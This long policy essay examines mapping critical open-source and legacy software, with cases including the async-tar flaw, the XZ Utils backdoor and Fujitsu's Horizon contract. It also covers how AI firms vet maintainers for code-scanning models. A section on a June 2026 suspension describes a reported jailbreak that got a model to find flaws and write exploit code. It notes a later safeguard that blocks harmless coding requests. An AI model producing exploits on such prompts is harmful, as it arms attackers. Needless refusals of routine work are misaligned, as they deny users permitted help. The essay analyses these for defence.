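SBOM tools can make mistakes. A 2023 study in *IEEE Security & Privacy* ran six of them on 26 open-source Java projects, and TechInformed reports that the tools could produce different sets of dependencies for the same project. That is a small sample in one language, and the tools have changed since. CISA believes that data quality has improved enough for recipients to expect accurate SBOMs. But its document does not cover checking their accuracy and completeness. For buyers who want to check, CISA suggests binary analysis, which examines the finished program for components missing from the SBOM.

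The lists need to be complete because CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed. If a tool has missed that component, a hospital that relies on the list will leave its system unrepaired.

Errors of this kind matter less for a ranking. If a tool misses libcurl in one product out of ten, libcurl will still rank near the top. An error that affects a whole class of software is more dangerous. For example, a tool that regularly misses C libraries would rank them all too low, and much of the code that handles encryption and network traffic is written in C.

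### Closed and private software

Open-source rankings leave out proprietary code. An AI company that relied only on them would miss the manufacturers of network-edge equipment, which are among the strongest candidates for early access. Market share and records of exploited flaws would be a better way to identify these manufacturers.

Counts of a library's mentions on GitHub also miss private use. A bank's internal programs are not on GitHub, so its reliance on a library adds nothing to the count. SBOMs could show this use, but suppliers often share them under access controls, and a bank has little reason to publish its own. The censuses obtained private data only because a few scanning companies already held it and agreed to provide it without customers' names.

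SBOMs for online services are awkward even for the buyer. Developers may change the software many times a day, and CISA warns that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both the provider and the buyer. It suggests that services provide the current list through an automated connection instead. The January memorandum advises agencies that request SBOMs from cloud platforms to specify the live production system, since a list for a test version could differ.

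### How quickly a map goes out of date

Denis Calderone, of the security consultancy Suzu Labs, told ReversingLabs that dependency maps are snapshots that start to become outdated almost as soon as software goes into use. He also cited incompatible build systems and SBOMs that are inconsistent across programming languages. CISA's remedy is a new SBOM for every new version. This keeps the supplier's list up to date, but buyers may still not know which version they are running. For example, a hospital may have the SBOM for version 9 of a pump's software while the pump on the ward still runs version 6.

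How much the age of the data matters depends on the job. Someone looking for every machine with a particular flawed version of curl needs today's data. Someone deciding which hundred libraries deserve a security engineer can probably use last year's, because the censuses found that companies are slow to drop libraries. Ranking libraries for early access is the second kind of job, but the 2024 census, whose data are now about three years old, will have missed newer packages for AI applications. An old ranking would place packages like LiteLLM, which attackers used to steal login details, too low.

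### A map that attackers can read

A list of important libraries with few maintainers would also help an attacker choose whom to deceive or impersonate. In 2024, an attacker hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, after spending about two years winning the trust of its only maintainer.

Keeping the whole map secret would achieve little, because an attacker can count contributors on GitHub and read dependencies from the registries, and AI makes that work easier. Information about which organisation runs which version of which component is much more sensitive, since an attacker with a new exploit could use it to identify vulnerable organisations. The censuses suggest a sensible compromise, which is to publish the ranking of packages and keep the customers' data private. Whoever holds the private data would become a target, and a single national collection would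 be the most attractive one.

Publishing the names of understaffed projects helps donors and volunteers find them. Telling the maintainers first, and offering to help secure their accounts before the list comes out, would reduce the risk of attackers targeting them and take little effort.

### The proposed code atlas

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA who now runs the security conference company RSAC, wants a much better map of open-source dependencies. ReversingLabs discusses her post calling for a $1 billion "Great Refactor Fund", with money from the leading AI companies and support from the United States and its allies. Its three parts are a "critical code atlas" of those dependencies, an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, and direct funding for maintainers, reviewers and security engineers.

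She wants the fund to map and test a billion lines of critical open-source code by the end of 2028. It would harden the 250 million lines that pose the greatest risk, and rewrite, formally verify or continuously secure at least 100 million of those in the most dangerous components.

The fund's name comes from a 2025 proposal by the AI policy researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published their plan to use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, with $100 million from the US government. They would start with widely used, under-resourced libraries that had caused severe vulnerabilities. Easterly's fund would have ten times the money and two years less time, and it adds the atlas.

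Plaintext Group's *Securing Open Source Software at the Source* had already recommended that the US government identify and list critical open-source software in need of support, and compared the software to public roads and bridges.

Experts who spoke to ReversingLabs liked the atlas but doubted anyone could finish it and keep it current. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, said the hard part is keeping such a map accurate and trusted as the software changes. He and Calderone both thought the work would take a consortium that included OpenSSF, government agencies and the large cloud providers, which can see what packages their customers install. ReversingLabs and Black Duck sell tools for inspecting software components, so they have an interest in the subject, but the censuses ran into the same problems.

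Bradley and Sastry's criteria seem a better basis for the atlas than the criticality score, because they combine wide use with a lack of resources and a poor record. The atlas would be useful long before it was complete. Alpha-Omega or Akrites could start with the few thousand libraries in the existing rankings, add the number of active maintainers for each, and ask power companies and hospitals which obscure components to include. A list of 500 libraries that people trust enough to fund is a more useful target than a billion lines of mapped code.

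### Testing the rankings

OpenSSF explains why it chose its signals but presents no evidence that the resulting scores identify the right projects. In April 2023 a user asked on the tool's public issue list whether there were any details on how the metrics and algorithm had been validated.

A researcher could test a ranking against past flaws by taking it as it stood in, say, 2021 and counting how many of the most damaging open-source flaws of the following years were in its top 1,000 projects. Running the same test on the criticality score, a count of direct dependents and a census would show which method best identified the affected projects in advance. The comparison should include a separate list of projects with many dependents and few contributors.

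The test is biased because researchers search famous projects harder and so find more flaws in them. AI scanning could correct for this. An AI company could scan a random sample of projects from all parts of the ranking, use the same amount of computing per line of code on each, and have people confirm the serious findings. If low-ranked libraries had as many serious flaws and as many organisations downstream as high-ranked ones, defenders who followed the ranking would be overlooking them. AI companies already hold some of the data. The Atlantic Council has asked them to publish anonymised figures on the cost of finding flaws, the relative security of different kinds of projects and the pace of their exchanges with maintainers.

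Inspectors could also test the maps against the software running at a few dozen hospitals, utilities and banks, including copied code and firmware. They would check how many of the components essential to these organisations appear near the top of each ranking. This would be slow and expensive, but the sample could be small, and it would cover the private and closed software that the other tests cannot.

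Finding important code is only part of choosing a target, since help may do little for a project that would have fixed its flaws anyway. A funder such as Alpha-Omega could measure the effect of help by offering an engineer's time to a random half of 200 projects near its cut-off, then comparing how many serious flaws each group had fixed in released versions after six months. If two-person libraries gained far more per week of an engineer's time than well-staffed projects, funders would have good reason to stop counting a shortage of contributors against a project.

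## Can a map lead to someone able and trusted to fix the code?

Suppose Alpha-Omega has chosen 500 libraries to help, but has only a list of package names with a score for each. Somebody has to trace each name to a person who can publish a repaired version, and then decide how far to trust that person.

### From a package name to a person

The first step is to find the source code. Registries such as npm and PyPI let publishers link a package to its repository, but publishers enter the link themselves and may leave it out or let it go out of date. Some projects now attach a signed record that ties each release to a repository, which is much better evidence of where the code came from. A C library like curl usually has no registry entry to start from.

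The link may also lead to the wrong repository. Developers often fork a library, improve it and publish it under a similar name. GitHub marks the copy as a fork only if they made it with GitHub's own fork feature. A flaw in the copy may come from the original, so the maintainers of the original and of any other copies need the report too.

npm, PyPI and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, list the accounts that can publish each package. An account name is not a person, though, and its holder may have lost interest years ago. GitHub does not show outsiders who has permission to change a repository. They have to infer it from who merges other people's changes.

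Anyone reporting a flaw then needs a private way to contact the project. Many projects explain how to report flaws in a file called SECURITY.md, and GitHub has a private reporting form that each project must switch on. Without either, the finder has to hunt for an address in old commits, or open a public issue and alert attackers as well. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should help a little. The Next Web reports that it requires open-source stewards, such as foundations, to keep a cybersecurity policy, but a volunteer working alone has no such duty.

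It is hard to tell whether anyone is still active on a project. OpenSSF's Scorecard gives full marks for maintenance to projects with about one commit a week over the past 90 days, so a finished library that rarely changes can score too low. A prompt reply to a message is better evidence, and a new release is better still.

Few published figures show how often these steps fail. Scorecard checks whether a project has a security policy and recent work, so anyone could count how many of its million projects lack one or the other. It does not record who can publish a release. It seems usually possible to find a contact address for a well-known project. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, with outside security firms handling much of the checking and contact. It knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, while VulnCheck counted 217 from the public ledger.

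Anthropic also counts how many findings maintainers acknowledge, meaning that somebody replied. A missing reply does not prove that a project is abandoned. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when Anthropic's teams approach maintainers, they consider how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have.

### What happened with async-tar

A flaw that the security company Edera found in August 2025 shows how these steps can go wrong. The tar format packs many files into one archive, and async-tar is a Rust library for reading and writing such archives. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* traces the flaw through four related packages:

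1. async-tar, the oldest of the four
2. tokio-tar, a fork of async-tar and the most popular of the four, with more than 5 million downloads
3. krata-tokio-tar, which Edera forked from tokio-tar for its own products
4. astral-tokio-tar, which the company Astral maintains and uses in uv, its installer for Python packages

async-tar was itself a fork. According to GitLab, all the affected packages derive from a version of an older library, tar-rs. Edera found that the older library handled the problem correctly, so a search that went straight to the original source would have found nothing wrong.

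The forks measured some files incorrectly. A tar archive can record a file's size in two places, an older header and a newer one. If the newer header gave the true size and the older one gave zero, the forks used the zero and read the file's contents as if they were the next entries in the archive. An attacker could therefore hide one archive inside another. A scanner would find only harmless files, while the installer would also unpack the hidden ones. Edera described an attack in which a malicious Python package replaces its own build instructions during installation and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

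Edera found the flaw on 21 August and had patches the next day. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar had a SECURITY.md file or a public contact, so Edera's staff asked around the Rust community to find out whom to contact. On 22 August they told the maintainers of all four packages about the flaw, along with the Rust Foundation and a few large projects that used the packages, which they picked by number of downloads. Everyone was to keep it secret for 60 days.

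Astral and tokio-tar's maintainer replied that same day. async-tar's maintainer acknowledged the report on 2 September and later wrote a separate patch, because async-tar's design differed too much for Edera's patch to fit. Edera and Astral published their fixes on 21 October. tokio-tar remained unpatched, although its maintainer had replied within a day.

A maintainer's reply is weak evidence that a fix will follow. Anthropic's 15-day rule for referring silent maintainers to a coordinator would not have triggered a referral for either async-tar or tokio-tar, but only one of them was fixed.

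Edera advised tokio-tar's users to move to Astral's version, and retired its own fork so that people would have one maintained package to choose. This was sensible, but it depended on each downstream project changing its code. Binstalk, a Rust installer, planned to switch packages or drop the dependency, and opa-wasm did not use the vulnerable function. Edera had no reply from the others, and it assumed that several more projects it did not know about were affected.

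heise online's *Vulnerability discovered in Rust library for tar archives* reports that the CVE entry for the flaw refers to Astral's package, although the flaw also affects async-tar and its other forks. A company that searched its software inventory only for that package would have missed tokio-tar, though GitLab's database has a separate advisory for it.

Alex Zenla, Edera's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that this was "a textbook case of the open-source abandonware crisis". One case can't show how common the problem is, but this one shows that the most downloaded package in a family can be one that nobody maintains, and a ranking by downloads would have put tokio-tar first.

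### Three packages that need different help

In an invented example, three packages, alder, birch and cedar, each have 3 million downloads a month and 20,000 projects that depend on them, so they rank equally by use. A scan finds 30 suspected flaws in each, three of them serious. Reading a report takes half an hour, the lower figure that the ImageMagick maintainer gave.

| | alder | birch | cedar |
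|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Linked, with signed releases | Linked | Dead link; two forks exist |
| Who can publish | Four people, two of them paid | One volunteer | One account, silent since 2021 |
| Security contact | SECURITY.md; reply in a day | Address in old commits; reply in nine days | None that works |
| Last release | Last month | Seven months ago | 2021 |
| Time for security work | 40 hours a week | 2 hours a week | None |
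| Time to read 30 reports | Under two days | Seven and a half weeks | Nobody to read them |

alder's team can take the raw findings, and probably the model too. They know the code, they can check the patches, and they will use the model on next month's changes.

birch's volunteer would spend nearly two months just reading, which is longer than the 30 days Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January 2027. If a security engineer first checks the reports and sends only the three serious ones with patches, the volunteer has an hour and a half of reading. Add an hour to review each patch and the job takes a little over two weeks. The other 27 reports can wait. A grant that pays for a second maintainer would do more for birch in the long run than either the scan or the model.

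Nobody can use a scan of cedar until someone takes responsibility for the code. The least disruptive option is to give a new maintainer control of the package's name, because existing users would then get repairs through their normal updates. Under PyPI's written policy for such transfers, a project counts as abandoned only if the owner cannot be reached, there has been no release for a year and the owner shows no activity on the project's home page. The alternative is to publish a repaired fork under a new name, but 20,000 projects would then have to switch to it themselves. Bodies such as Akrites offer to act as maintainer of last resort.

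Whoever takes over the name cedar can send code to everyone who uses it. A second maintainer for birch can do the same to birch's users, so an attacker would want either role.

### How the XZ Utils attacker became a maintainer

For years, the compression tool XZ Utils depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health had limited what he could do. Many researchers now think those accounts were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases.

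In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor, a hidden way into some Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it the following month after noticing that logins were using too much processing power. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that the attacker rose gradually within the project over three years and that automated security tools had not detected the backdoor. A software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have helped, since XZ Utils was a legitimate component.

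The ability to publish releases mattered more than the ability to edit the code. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release files but not in the public repository, where other developers might have noticed it. An AI company that vets only people who commit code could overlook the person who assembles the releases.

Jia Tan also changed the settings in Google's OSS-Fuzz so that its reports about XZ would go to Jia Tan. OSS Scanner has a similar weakness, because Jia Tan would have passed its check that applicants are core maintainers. A similar attacker could now receive a list of real flaws in software installed on millions of machines and tell no one. This would be easy because most of these reports have no publication deadline. Sending each report to two maintainers where a project has them, and asking for an answer by a set date, would help.

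Giving such a person the model would be worse. An attacker who can already publish XZ releases does not need AI to put a backdoor in XZ, but could use a strong model to search for flaws in programs they have no authority over. Commit rights to one library are a good reason to help someone with that library, but a poor reason to let them probe everyone else's software. An AI company would struggle to restrict users to code they maintain, because anyone can download the code of curl and present it as their own.

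But Collin was a more typical maintainer than Jia Tan. He was a competent volunteer with too much to do, and the attacker took advantage of his exhaustion. With a trusted second reviewer in 2022, he would have been much less tempted by the offer of help. Refusing help to lone volunteers because they are hard to vet would leave more projects as vulnerable as XZ was.

### How AI companies vet maintainers now

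The most detailed public rules for vetting maintainers come from Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, which cover the free Claude subscription for up to 10,000 people. An applicant must meet at least one measure of importance. Examples are:

- 500 dependent repositories or 100 dependent packages
- 200,000 downloads a month
- listed committer or maintainer status in a recognised foundation or language project
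- a criticality score of at least 0.4 for a project they maintain

People who miss every threshold can apply at Anthropic's discretion if others depend heavily on their project.

These rules are better than the ones Anthropic started with. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) listed the original thresholds in February as 5,000 GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like, or a million monthly npm downloads. Few people give a star to a compression library, but counting dependents brings in code that people use without knowing it. The invented project from earlier, with two maintainers and a score of 0.42, would just qualify.

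Applicants also need a GitHub account at least two years old and public activity in the last 90 days. These tests screen out new accounts, but Jia Tan would have passed them by early 2023, with a two-year-old account and a steady record of contributions. Anthropic can also disqualify people who inflate their figures with bots or bought engagement, but Jia Tan's early patches were mostly real work.

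OpenAI's offer to maintainers is less specific. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, reported that OpenAI asked applicants for information such as their project's stars, downloads or importance. The offer included "conditional access" to Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool.

The light checks are reasonable for an ordinary subscription, where the usual safeguards against hacking still apply, but they would be inadequate for a model with those safeguards reduced. The two-day target for decisions on Defense Access leaves enough time to confirm that someone maintains a project, but an attacker willing to work on the project for three years would pass that check.

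### The June 2026 suspension

Governments may also decide which maintainers are acceptable, using criteria that have little to do with their work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

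The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could do the same. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which is what a maintainer would want to ask.

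Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had previously had access to Mythos. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) cites reports that around 100 organisations were the first to regain it, all of them American operators or defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with officials on Mythos access for its other partners, including those abroad.

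So for a few days at the end of June, access returned to owners first, as the case for serving them first recommends, but it also depended on nationality. An approved American power company could have used Mythos 5 to search curl, while Stenberg, who is Swedish, could not use it to repair anything. The restriction would have split many volunteer teams, whose members often live in several countries and may never have asked about each other's citizenship.

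Different rules also exclude different people. Anthropic's terms for free subscriptions depend on where a maintainer lives and on US sanctions and export law, while the June order depended on citizenship. A German developer living in Boston would meet the residence condition but not the citizenship one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If AI companies adopt such controls, volunteers may have to prove their nationality before they can work on the code they wrote.

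Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order proved a previously theoretical risk. Countries without a leading AI company depend on access that another state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, with downloadable models as a fallback. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins.

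The fallback would serve maintainers fairly well, because they mostly need to find and repair flaws, and Kimi K3 is close to the restricted models at finding them. It is weaker at writing exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment in which it took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. On finding flaws, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that the security company Aisle, which combines several models, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one. The comparison covers one batch from one project, and Aisle may have searched curl harder, but it suggests that a maintainer who loses the strongest model can keep working.

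A sudden shutdown does more damage in the middle of a repair, when a maintainer might have dozens of half-checked findings and depend on the model to test the patches. The settlement also had a lasting drawback, because Anthropic's new safeguard against the reported jailbreak blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocked a Fable user's request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

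Just Security wants American defence officials to examine who governs the open-source components in their most sensitive systems, including any foreign influence. Its example is easyjson, a widely used Go library hosted by an account linked to the Russian technology company VK, whose chief executive is under US sanctions. Nobody found anything malicious in the library. Such a review is reasonable for a missile system, where the buyer can choose another library. It is a poor way to decide whom to help, because if the Russian engineers cannot get a report about a flaw in easyjson, every American company that uses it stays exposed. A nationality test would also have been hard to apply to Jia Tan, whose real identity is still unknown.

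### Comparing the safeguards

AI companies have three main ways to help maintainers without trusting them completely. They can check a person's identity before giving access to a model, send findings without giving access, or work through a foundation that already knows the person.

| | Identity checks | Findings without the model | Access through a foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to other people's software | Remains if a dishonest person passes | Very low | Low if foundation staff run the model |
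| Danger to the maintainer's own project | Remains | Remains, if the only recipient is dishonest | Lower if several people see findings and approve releases |
| Who misses out | Pseudonymous maintainers and people in excluded countries | Projects with nobody to read reports | Projects that belong to no foundation |
| Effect of a rule based on nationality | Direct | Probably smaller | Depends on the foundation's country and its volunteers |

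An identity check makes it harder for one person to pose as five, as somebody probably did to Collin, and gives investigators a name after an attack. But a government that plans an attack over three years could supply real documents, and an honest developer may have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym.

Sharing findings poses far less risk to other people's software than giving out access to a model. Findings are also easier to share across borders, since a report about someone's own code doesn't give them access to a model, though a stricter government order could cover both findings and access. In June, the scanning would also have had to move to another model.

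Apache's arrangement does the most to address the problem in XZ. Apache requires at least three members of a project's committee to approve each release, so a single dishonest maintainer would have to deceive at least two colleagues. That is difficult but possible, especially if they approve releases without checking that the packaged files match the source. Because Apache ran the scans centrally, Anthropic also had to vet only a handful of people. But most small libraries belong to no foundation, and birch's volunteer may not want the meetings and paperwork that come with joining one.

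Most maintainers, then, should receive findings first, and should only have to prove that they can publish the package. AI companies could reserve less restricted models for people vouched for by a foundation or several other maintainers, and ask those people for identity documents. Nationality should matter only where the law requires it.

### Measuring how often the trail runs out

A foundation could find out within a few months how many entries on a ranking lead to a maintainer who can be reached and can release a fix. It would randomly sample 500 of the top few thousand libraries and give a researcher half a day on each. The researcher would record whether they found the true source, an account that can publish, a working private contact and a reply. They would then offer the maintainer a small, harmless improvement and check whether a new release included it within 30 days. Without that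 last step, the quick reply from tokio-tar would have looked like success.

If nine in ten libraries in the sample got a fixed release, AI companies could deal with maintainers directly and leave the rest to bodies such as Akrites. If a third ended without one, as tokio-tar did, funding people to take over abandoned packages and move their users elsewhere would be more useful than another scanning service. The sample should include old C libraries.

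Judging whether maintainers can be trusted requires a different kind of evidence. AI companies could hire testers to build up fake maintainer identities and apply for access, with the consent of the registries and foundations involved. They could also publish how much misuse came from each type of access, and how many maintainers they refused because of their nationality or where they live. If most misuse involved stolen accounts, stronger login checks would do more good than background checks on every maintainer.

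## Who can repair outsourced and legacy systems?

Anyone can read the source code of XZ Utils and see who has changed it, but outsiders cannot do that for Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, or for most of the programs that governments use to collect tax and banks use to move money. Public registries do not list these programs. A software bill of materials may name the open-source libraries inside such a system, but the owner's staff or a contractor wrote the rest for a single customer.

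A repair to private code usually protects one organisation, while a repair to a shared library can protect thousands of products. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, says general-purpose patches should be open source but accepts that some flaws will need bespoke ones. Private code has some protection because its source isn't public. Attackers can run a model over curl's source whenever they like, but they would have to steal Horizon's source or probe the running system.

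### Old systems in the American and British governments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 major agencies to name the old systems they most needed to replace. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, running costs, vendor support and security risk. The 11 highest-scoring systems were about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. They process taxes, manage defence contracts and support patient care, among other things.

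Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages. Both of the Treasury's systems use COBOL, a business language from 1959, and assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. Four of the 11 have some unsupported hardware or software. No vendor supports any part of a Department of the Interior system that helps operate certain dams and power plants.

Replacing the hardware doesn't solve the problem. One of the Treasury's tax systems was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware had been in use for only six months because the agency had replaced the computers and kept the programs.

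Seven of the 11 systems have known vulnerabilities that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the system, so a model that finds more flaws would be of limited use there. The agencies can still reduce the danger, as one has done by isolating its system from the internet and from the department's network.

GAO also found that agencies have trouble hiring people who know the old languages and may have to pay a premium for specialist staff or contractors. Replacing the systems would remove that dependence but takes many years. By February 2025, agencies had replaced or modernised three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services expects to finish work on its system in 2035. Agencies had complete modernisation plans for only three of the 11 systems on the newer list.

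There is little money for this work compared with the cost of running existing systems. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that the fund has invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects since 2018. In 2025 alone, 24 federal agencies planned to spend about 80 times as much on running and maintaining their existing IT, although nobody knows how much of that goes to legacy systems. *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), by the IT contractor CGI, describes a bill introduced in April 2026 that would make agencies list every legacy system they use.

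Britain has similar gaps. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* found that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 legacy systems were to attack, and that one in three of its cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reported that 28% of the 228 systems, about 64, had a red rating, the highest level of risk. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over 'dangerously outdated' government IT systems* reported that nearly a quarter of 319 systems, almost 80, had a red rating by January 2025. The share fell while the number rose, probably because departments had assessed more systems.

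City AM took its figures from Re:State, a think tank whose report had the support of a data-centre company. Re:State also found that about 15% of public bodies could not accurately describe their own legacy technology. An AI company that asked those bodies which systems to scan first would not get a reliable answer.

### What decides who can make a change

Suppose the bank in the earlier example finds a flaw in the part of its payment system that the contractor wrote. To repair it, the bank needs the source code, the version that programmers edit, because the running system contains machine instructions, which are much harder to change safely. The bank also needs the tools that turn the source code into a working program, and these may be as old as the system.

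Having the code does not give the bank the right to change it. The contractor may have kept the copyright and given the bank only a licence to use the system, and some parts may belong to a third company.

Somebody must then test the repair and accept responsibility for it. A bank's payment system exchanges messages with other banks, so a small change can cause failures elsewhere. If the bank changes the code itself, the contractor may refuse to take responsibility for later faults, leaving the bank without support for the repaired system.

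Many repairs also depend on who pays. A maintenance contract typically covers faults that stop the system from meeting its specification. A security flaw that no attacker has used may not count as one. If it doesn't, the contractor can quote a price for the repair, and the system's owner must find the money before work begins.

The people who wrote contracts in the 1990s could hardly have anticipated the use of AI to analyse code. Sending code to a model on an AI company's servers discloses it to that company, which a confidentiality clause may forbid. The early terms for Claude Code Security also excluded third-party code. A bank could avoid the disclosure by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but only if it has a copy of the code and permission to analyse it.

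### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Horizon is unusually well documented because of the harm it did. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run its branches, over cash shortfalls that Horizon had reported. Errors in the software could create false shortfalls, and Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. A public inquiry has published the contracts, emails and testimony.

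The Post Office signed the Horizon contract in July 1999 with ICL, which belonged to the Japanese company Fujitsu. BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* reports that the Post Office did not own the system's core code. Two months before the signing, a document sent to the prime minister, Tony Blair, warned that ICL would not grant permanent licences for all the intellectual property, and that a future owner of those rights could force the Post Office into an expensive settlement.

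Michael Young, who ran the Post Office's operations from 2008 to 2012, recalled in *First Witness Statement of Michael Young* (2024) that the Post Office did not own Horizon's intellectual property and had no clause allowing it to insist on a full audit that included the code. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that he had "very few levers that I could pull, contractually or otherwise". His account of the contract relied partly on what colleagues told him, because he had asked for the whole contract and never received it. But the BBC's reporting and the Post Office's later attempts to leave Fujitsu support it.

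Patterson (2024), in *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, explains that changes to the contract between Fujitsu and the Post Office took effect only after representatives of both had signed a formal change note. These notes also defined new or withdrawn services. The contract had gone through 23 major versions by 2024. Fujitsu had a duty to maintain the system with due skill and care, so the Post Office did not have to negotiate every ordinary bug fix. But Patterson adds that the companies could accept software into live use with known defects, relying on a workaround or a later repair.

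Fujitsu's own developers did not have free access to all of Horizon's source code either. The first version of Horizon relied on Riposte, a product made by Escher. A witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that the development team could see Escher's source code only if it was absolutely necessary. In that period, Fujitsu would have needed Escher's cooperation to use even a strong AI model on the whole system. Fujitsu removed Riposte when it launched Horizon Online in 2010.

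A bug from September 2010 shows how Fujitsu and the Post Office worked together. After an unusual sequence of button presses, the receipts and payments in a branch's accounts no longer matched. The fault affected 62 branches. Testing and the pilot had not revealed it, but Fujitsu's monitoring detected it in live use, and Fujitsu reported it to the Post Office's service desk. According to a Post Office email from the following February, Fujitsu quickly closed its fault record.

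Fujitsu, the contractor, had the tools and knowledge to notice the fault, which supports giving defensive AI to contractors. But the Post Office had to rely on Fujitsu to explain what had happened. Managers had also held back the letters notifying the affected branches, so better technology would not have solved the whole problem.

The Post Office could have to pay extra even to check its own records. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Transcript (15/10/2024)* (2024), Young explains that the Post Office owned the branch data while Fujitsu owned the code. The contract set aside a sum each year for retrieving data from Fujitsu, and the Post Office paid more once that ran out.

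### Trying to leave the contractor

The Post Office has wanted to change supplier since 2012. An attempt to replace Horizon with an IBM system failed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million, and the BBC counts more than £600 million of extensions to the Fujitsu contract since the search began. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that the Post Office could not leave Fujitsu because it lacked rights to the code.

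The Post Office obtained better terms from Fujitsu in 2021. Post Office's *IT services* (2021) describes an amendment that added a process for getting access to specified Fujitsu intellectual property, a process for replacing hardware and software at the end of its life, and a duty on Fujitsu to help a new supplier take over. The Post Office expected a cloud provider to replace Fujitsu's data centres by March 2023. It later abandoned the move because of technical problems that it could not fix at a reasonable cost, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*.

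In 2023 the Post Office paid £10 million for a licence to Horizon software and code. It is unclear whether the licence covers the core that processes transactions.

Even with rights to the code, the Post Office still depended on Fujitsu. In *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), it justified paying Fujitsu another £41 million to run Horizon until March 2027. It described Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages, and ruled out simply handing it to another supplier. It also feared losing know-how in the transfer. About £3 million of the money was for upgrading parts at the end of their life, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had to agree work orders before spending any of it.

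In May 2026 the Post Office chose Accenture, a consultancy, to take over Horizon while new systems are built. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Accenture will take on Fujitsu's knowledge, ways of working and "key people". The Post Office is therefore paying for experienced staff to move as well as for the code.

A witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the Post Office had 45 of its own staff managing the Horizon service that Fujitsu provided. But managing a supplier takes different skills from changing its code, so an AI model would not by itself enable these staff to maintain Horizon.

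Dependence can also move from one supplier to another. The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office* reported that the Post Office awarded Accenture work on its back-office systems without competition, as the only supplier capable of doing it. That contract excludes Horizon, but it began the month before Accenture won the Horizon work.

### Remedies in contracts and procurement rules

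In *Failing to secure ownership of IP means more costs on the Horizon*, the law firm Marks & Clerk concludes that customers should secure ownership of the intellectual property when they sign the contract. US defence procurement rules go some way towards this by giving the government unlimited rights in non-commercial software that a contractor develops entirely at public expense. These rights are much less useful if the contract never required the contractor to deliver the source code.

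Source-code escrow is an older remedy. The contractor deposits the code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, typically the contractor going bankrupt or failing to maintain the system. Escrow would have done little for the Post Office, whose supplier was solvent and still providing the service. The deposit can also go out of date, and unless somebody tests it, it may lack the tools needed to rebuild the program.

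The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical outsourced technology to give the customer rights of access, inspection and audit, and to provide for a transition when the contract ends. A bank with these rights is better placed than the Post Office was, but a right to inspect a contractor does not necessarily include a right to copy its code and give it to an AI model.

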